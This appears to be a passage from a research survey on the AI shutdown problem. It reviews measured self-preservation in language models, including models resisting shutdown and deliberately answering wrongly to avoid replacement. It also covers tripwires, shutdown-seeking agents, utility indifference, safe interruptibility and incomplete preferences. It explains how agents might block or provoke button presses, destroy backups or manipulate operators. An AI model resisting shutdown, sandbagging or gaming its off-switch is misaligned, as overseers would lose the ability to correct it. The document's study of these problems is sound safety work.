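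According to Thorstad, Dmitri Gallow also finds in his formal work that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. But Gallow argues that disempowering humanity might close options, for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. An agent can also prefer to keep an option available without preferring to make it as secure as possible. It might avoid shutting itself down today and still do nothing about a small risk that somebody will shut it down next year. In the terms used earlier, v_alive exceeds v_end, but δ is too small to make acting on that risk worthwhile.

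### Measured self-preservation in language models

In *SURVAIVAL*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models tools and put them in 142 scenarios where a simulated human handed them a decision about their own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. The models showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, ranging from protesting but then complying to blocking the change. The rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

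These rates cannot confirm or refute the theorems, because the theorems concern optimal policies for known reward functions, and nobody knows what reward function, if any, describes a language model. Zhang and colleagues also wrote most of the scenarios to put pressure on the agent, so the scenarios are not a random sample of situations. A model may resist shutdown because it is playing a character that would, and Zhang and colleagues make no claim about intent.

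Comparisons between matched scenarios are more informative because they change one of the conditions for instrumental self-preservation and keep the decision the same. A coding agent that had to uninstall itself and delete its memory showed self-preservation in 10% of episodes. The rate was 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes, as we would expect if the models were protecting something other than themselves. In another pair, a model taking a short knowledge test gave wrong answers on purpose in 5% of episodes when the score had no consequences for it, and in 24% when doing well meant that another model would replace it and its weights would be deleted.

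## Agents designed to accept or seek shutdown

An agent has a reason to protect itself only if it values continuing more than ending, so a designer can try to change those values. Martin and colleagues suggest negative rewards, which would lead an agent to destroy itself as soon as it could. Other researchers have proposed making shutdown an agent's only goal, compensating it for being shut down, keeping interruptions out of what it learns, or removing its preferences about how long it runs.

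### Negative rewards as a tripwire

In AI safety, a tripwire is a mechanism that stops a system when it shows signs of becoming dangerous. The designer usually has to specify those signs, such as an attempt to reach the internet, in advance. Martin and colleagues doubt that any explicit condition could withstand an agent intelligent enough to look for ways around it.

Their alternative relies on Theorem 8, which shows that AIμ chooses certain, immediate death if all its rewards are negative. As long as such an agent is too weak to destroy itself, it works for the least negative rewards it can get. Once it is competent enough to destroy itself, it does so instead of improving itself further. Nobody has to specify, check or enforce a shutdown condition, and the agent has no incentive to evade the tripwire, because triggering it is the best outcome available. Martin and colleagues call the proposal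 tentative and acknowledge that a death-seeking agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design problem.

The designer still sets the condition for shutdown through the barriers around the agent. The agent stops when it is able to destroy itself, which may not be when it becomes dangerous. If an off switch is within reach, it stops before doing any useful work. If its hardware is well guarded, it may learn to deceive or harm people long before it can destroy itself. It may even improve itself to get past the barriers, although the tripwire was supposed to prevent such self-improvement.

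Penalties may not stop an agent that seeks death from causing harm to reach it. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 0, ordinary work brings −0.2 per cycle, and any harmful act brings −1. A harmful route to death that takes n cycles has a value of −(1 − γ^n), compared with −0.2 for working for ever. With γ = 0.9, the agent prefers the harmful route if it takes at most two cycles. With γ = 0.99, it does so for routes of up to 22 cycles. Designers can make harmful routes less attractive by raising the reward for work. At −0.005 per cycle and γ = 0.99, even a one-cycle harmful route is worse than working for ever. But this deters only harms that lower the reward.

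The agent could also provoke others into destroying it. Suppose that γ = 0.99, work has a value of −0.2, and one harmful act leads the operators to shut the agent down for good with probability 1/2. The act then has a value of −0.01 + 0.99 × 1/2 × (−0.2), or about −0.11, which is better than −0.2. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) warned that an agent that values shutdown too highly and cannot press its own shutdown button might deliberately do harm to convince its programmers to press it.

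Shutdown also has to be permanent. No cycles pass while a universal agent is off, so if the operators will certainly restart it in the same position, shutdown is worth −0.2, no better than continuing to run. The agent then has a reason to destroy its backups or to make sure nobody wants to run it again. Nothing that happens after its death affects its value, so it has no reason to prefer being switched off quietly to being destroyed in an explosion.

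An agent that has to learn about its environment is even less predictable. It may give up on a way of dying after a few failed attempts, and the tripwire would then still be in place but would not work.

### Shutdown as the only goal

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) develop a similar idea without relying on missing probability. They propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down, placed in an "unfriendly environment" that prevents this until the AI has done something useful or developed a dangerous capability. For example, the designers could lock the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code and offer to open it in return for completed tasks. If the AI learns to hack, it will open the safe and press the button instead of using the skill against people. Similarly, a robot might work in a locked room with its shutdown button just outside the door.

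They claim three benefits. First, the goal is easier to specify than human flourishing, since shutdown could mean that the AI's use of computing power falls below a threshold. Second, it works as a tripwire. Third, it avoids what they call entrenchment, in which an agent keeps using resources to make sure that it has succeeded. An AI that wants at least a thousand paperclips may make a million and go on counting them because it is never quite certain that it has enough, whereas an AI that has shut down cannot do anything more.

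An AI that seeks shutdown might still entrench itself before attempting it. Goldstein and Robinson consider an AI that disempowers humanity first because it fears that a failed attempt would prevent it from ever trying again. They reply that a reasonable attempt at shutdown would be more reliable, because people might resist a takeover and could also shut the AI down at once if they noticed one. This reply is persuasive only if the AI has an easy way to shut down, which the unfriendly environment is designed to deny it.

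Rewarding shutdown is not simple either. Goldstein and Robinson suggest a large reward for pressing the button, but point out that the AI may learn to value the button itself and disable it so that it can keep pressing without being shut down. For a universal agent with γ = 0.9 and no other source of reward, a single reward of 1 followed by death has a value of 0.1, while pressing a disabled button forever has a value of 1. They mention the negative rewards of Martin and colleagues as a possible remedy, since these leave the agent no reward to collect by staying alive.

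The main objection to the proposal is that the AI will manipulate people into shutting it down, which would make it either unsafe or useless. Goldstein and Robinson reply that such failures are safe and that designers can learn from them. If an AI meant to draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures to get itself turned off, its designers can change the environment and start again. Goldstein and Robinson also suggest responding to misbehaviour with a "slow shutdown", in which the AI keeps running for a while with too little computing power to do anything.

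A slow shutdown can deter misbehaviour if it makes the agent live through more cycles. Suppose that every cycle of existence gives a reward of −1 and γ = 0.9. An honest task that takes five cycles and then earns shutdown has a value of −0.41. Misbehaviour that brings shutdown after one cycle has a value of −0.10, so the agent misbehaves. If the slow shutdown extends this to ten cycles, the value of misbehaviour falls to −0.65 and the agent does the task. Slowing the agent's hardware without adding cycles would not deter it, because a universal agent counts cycles, not hours. For the method to work, the operators must also catch the misbehaviour before it does great damage.

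Goldstein and Robinson also reply that developers could use shutdown-seeking AIs only to test the development process and then deploy AIs with other goals. This avoids manipulation by deployed systems, but they admit that those systems no longer have the tripwire. They also concede that a shutdown-seeking AI may resist the removal of its goal, and that one with unusual ideas about identity might count all its copies as itself and try to destroy the whole world to make sure they were gone.

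### Compensation for being shut down

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it. They study a simple case, the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, ensures that any agents it builds also obey the button, and otherwise pursues its normal goal.

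In the paper's model, the agent acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. Its utility function is U_N, the normal goal, if they have not pressed it, and U_S, which rewards shutting down, if they have. The paper proves that the agent will give up some utility to prevent the press if the reward for shutting down is too low, and to cause the press if the reward is too high.

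A small example shows both failures. If the agent leaves the button alone, its normal work is worth 10 and the programmers press the button with 50% probability. It can also block the button, which lowers this probability to 10%, or provoke the programmers, which raises it to 90%. Either action reduces the value of its normal work by 1.

| Payoff for shutting down | Leave alone | Block | Provoke | Choice |
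|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 2.7 | Block |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 | Provoke |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 | Leave alone |
| 2, plus compensation | 10.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | Leave alone |

A fixed payoff of 10 works only while the agent's prospects stay the same. If it wins a lottery and its normal work is suddenly worth 30, leaving the button alone is worth 20 and blocking it 27.1. Utility indifference, a technique that Soares and colleagues adapt from Stuart Armstrong, solves this by adding a compensating term to the shutdown payoff:

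f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

Here a is the agent's first action. If the agent leaves the button alone, f is 10 − 2 = 8, so shutting down brings a total of 10, the same as the agent would expect if nobody pressed the button. If it blocks the button, f is 9 − 2 = 7 and the total is 9. The agent gains nothing by changing the probability of shutdown, so it will not give up even a little utility to change it. When someone does press the button, f is already fixed, so the agent maximizes U_S by shutting down.

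The result is an agent that chooses its first action as if it were certain that nobody would press the button. For a universal agent, this amounts to Solomonoff normalisation. Let X be the part of an action's value that comes from percepts, and L the probability that none arrives. To compensate the agent for silence, we give silence the value that the agent expects if a percept does arrive, which is X/(1 − L). The total is then

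X + L × X/(1 − L) = X/(1 − L)

Normalisation divides by 1 − L at each step. In the perilous environment, where action 2 brings a reward of 2 or ends the interaction, the compensated agent therefore takes action 2 in every cycle. This is harmless if the interaction ends because the operators have pressed a button, but if it ends because the hardware has burned out, the agent is taking no care of its hardware.

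### Where compensation fails

Soares and colleagues describe two further flaws in compensation. Because the agent acts as if nobody will press the button, it makes no effort to keep the button useful. Suppose it writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines stop when someone presses the button takes even slightly more effort, the agent will not do it. However severely U_S penalises machines that keep running, the compensating term offsets the penalty.

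The agent may also "manage the news". Suppose U_N is 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10. The compensation after tails is also based on 10, so the agent builds the arm. By the same reasoning, it might take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down unless they succeed.

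Soares and colleagues think that counterfactual reasoning might fix the second flaw. An agent would then calculate what it would have earned if nobody had pressed the button in the same circumstances, which is 0 after tails. The first flaw seems harder to remove because it follows from the balancing itself. They also note that it is difficult to say what U_S should reward. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people by stopping all its machines at once, but dismantling everything safely could keep the agent running for days.

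### Interruptions that do not count

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong study a more modest problem, in which a human repeatedly interrupts an agent and the agent then resumes. A robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human has to switch off the robot and bring it inside, so it earns nothing. These interruptions reduce the average reward for carrying to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers consider carrying more important.

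"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour rather than as part of its environment. When someone presses an interruption button at time t, the agent follows a separate interruption policy with probability θ_t and otherwise follows its own. θ_t rises towards one over time, because constant interruptions early on could prevent the agent from exploring enough to learn its task.

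An agent is safely interruptible if, for every rule about when to interrupt it and every interruption policy, some such sequence of θ_t lets it learn to act optimally for a world with no further interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong compare the agent with an optimal one that starts from the same interrupted history, so the agent doesn't have to make up for reward it has already lost.

Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, estimates the reward that will follow an action from the value of the best next action, whether or not the agent takes it, so forcing the agent to do something else does not distort the estimate. Q-learning is safely interruptible in a world with finitely many states, all reachable from one another, provided it keeps exploring. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, uses the value of the action the agent takes next, so interruptions lower its estimate of the situations in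 which they occur. In one example, Sarsa learns to collect a reward of 0.9 per step instead of 1, because the way to the higher reward leads through a place where humans interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong correct this by using an action drawn from the agent's own policy in place of the one imposed by the interruption.

They consider AIXI a poor candidate because it is not asymptotically optimal. They turn instead to an agent that Tor Lattimore and Hutter designed for deterministic computable environments. This agent follows the best policy for the first environment on a list that fits its history, and occasionally explores at random for a longer and longer time. With slightly more frequent exploration, it is safely interruptible in the weak sense, meaning on average over time, if

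θ_t = 1 − 1/log(t + 1)

This sequence approaches 1 so slowly that, with natural logarithms, the button still fails about 14% of the time at step 1,000 and 7% at step one million. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether it could increase faster. The agent is also of a type whose thorough exploration is dangerous, as Cohen and colleagues showed.

During an interruption in this sense, the agent continues to receive percepts while another policy acts for it, and it later resumes its own policy, so the interruption is not death. The theorem concerns what the agent learns after many interruptions, whereas a permanent shutdown leaves no later steps in which to learn. If the true environment stops sending percepts when someone presses the button, the loss is part of the environment, and a universal agent that believes this will take it into account like any other danger.

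### No preference between a short life and a long one

Utility indifference requires an exact balance, and researchers have recently tried to avoid this requirement. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved that agents meeting some seemingly innocuous conditions will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown, even when they must give up something they value to do so. One condition is that the agent's preferences are complete. If such an agent is indifferent between a short life and a long one, the slightest improvement to either makes it prefer that one, which gives it a reason to seek or resist shutdown.

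*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes giving up completeness. The agent would have preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths, however much better one of them became. Thornley compares this to someone who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but who prefers mint with the chips to mint without. Giving each flavour a single number cannot represent these attitudes. AIXI therefore cannot have such preferences, because it gives every policy a number and picks the policy with the highest.

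When the outcome is uncertain, Thornley adds the condition that an agent will not give up anything it values to make one outcome more likely than another if it has no preference between them. The agent then never makes a sacrifice to change how long it will live. For example, a misaligned agent that cares only about paperclips would allow shutdown rather than spend one paperclip on resisting it.

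| Action | Chance of short life | Paperclips in short life | Chance of long life | Paperclips in long life | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 10% | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 90% | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the actions separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip than resisting in both a short life and a long one, so the agent allows it, even though nobody wanted it to have the goal of making paperclips.

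Under further conditions, such an agent acts as if it were certain that it could not affect its chance of shutdown at any moment. This differs from utility indifference, which makes an agent plan as if shutdown would never happen. A fixed shut-off point that the agent really could not move would also give it nothing to resist. However, Gibson (2023) argues in *Synthesizing Methuselah* that building one into a morally significant AI would be an unjustified harm.

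Thornley suggests training these preferences by giving an agent less reward when it repeatedly chooses lives of the same length, and hiding its earlier choices from it, so that its best policy is to choose at random. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way to collect coins in small grid worlds. The agents learned to choose almost evenly between short and long games and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in each.

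Thorstad objects that this carries a high "safety tax", a loss of performance for the sake of safety. If a short game offers one coin and a long one 100, an ordinary agent extends the game and collects 100, while an agent that picks each length with equal probability collects 50.5 on average. The loss has no upper limit. A similar problem arises if a flat battery counts as shutdown, because a robot that will not give up coins to delay shutdown will not give up one to recharge.

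Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as hard as the theorems suggest, because a request to shut down gives the agent information about the risk of continuing. Suppose an agent that cares about people expects a benefit of 10 from continuing, with a 0.1% risk of a disaster worth −1,000. Continuing is worth about 9. If a human urgently asks the agent to stop, and it raises its estimate of the risk to 5%, continuing is worth about −40, so the agent has its own reason to comply. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also studies shutdown for a robot whose payoff is the realisation of human preferences, and requires that the robot's ranking of tasks and its ranking of shutdown settings not depend on each other.

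Soares and colleagues had already argued that uncertainty about its goal is not enough to make an agent accept shutdown. An agent meant to maximise people's internal satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist being turned off before it could drug everyone. AIXI treats a shutdown request as an observation, which matters only if it predicts reward.

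### What the designer has to get right

A designer who wants a universal agent to avoid death only needs to keep its rewards above the value of death. But the agent will then tend to protect itself against its designers too, so the rest of the reward function has to be right before anyone switches the agent on.

A designer who wants the agent to seek death can use any negative rewards. The barriers that keep the agent from dying are harder to design, because they must hold until it has done its work and fail before it becomes dangerous. Harmful ways of dying must also carry a larger total penalty than waiting, which requires a reward signal that distinguishes them from harmless ones.

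Indifference requires the right amount of compensation, and how large an error is tolerable depends on how much utility the agent loses by interfering with the button. In the earlier example, an error of ε in the compensation makes leaving the button alone worth 10 + 0.5ε, blocking it worth 9 + 0.1ε, and provoking the programmers worth 9 + 0.9ε. The agent leaves the button alone as long as the error is smaller than 2.5 in either direction. If the agent loses 0.01 by interfering instead of 1, the error must be smaller than 0.025. A more capable agent can probably interfere with less loss, so it needs more exact compensation.

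Thornley's proposal needs no such amount, and it works even if the agent has the wrong goal. But it requires training that removes every preference between lives of different lengths, and it guarantees that the agent will allow shutdown only in cases where resisting would have some downside for the agent.
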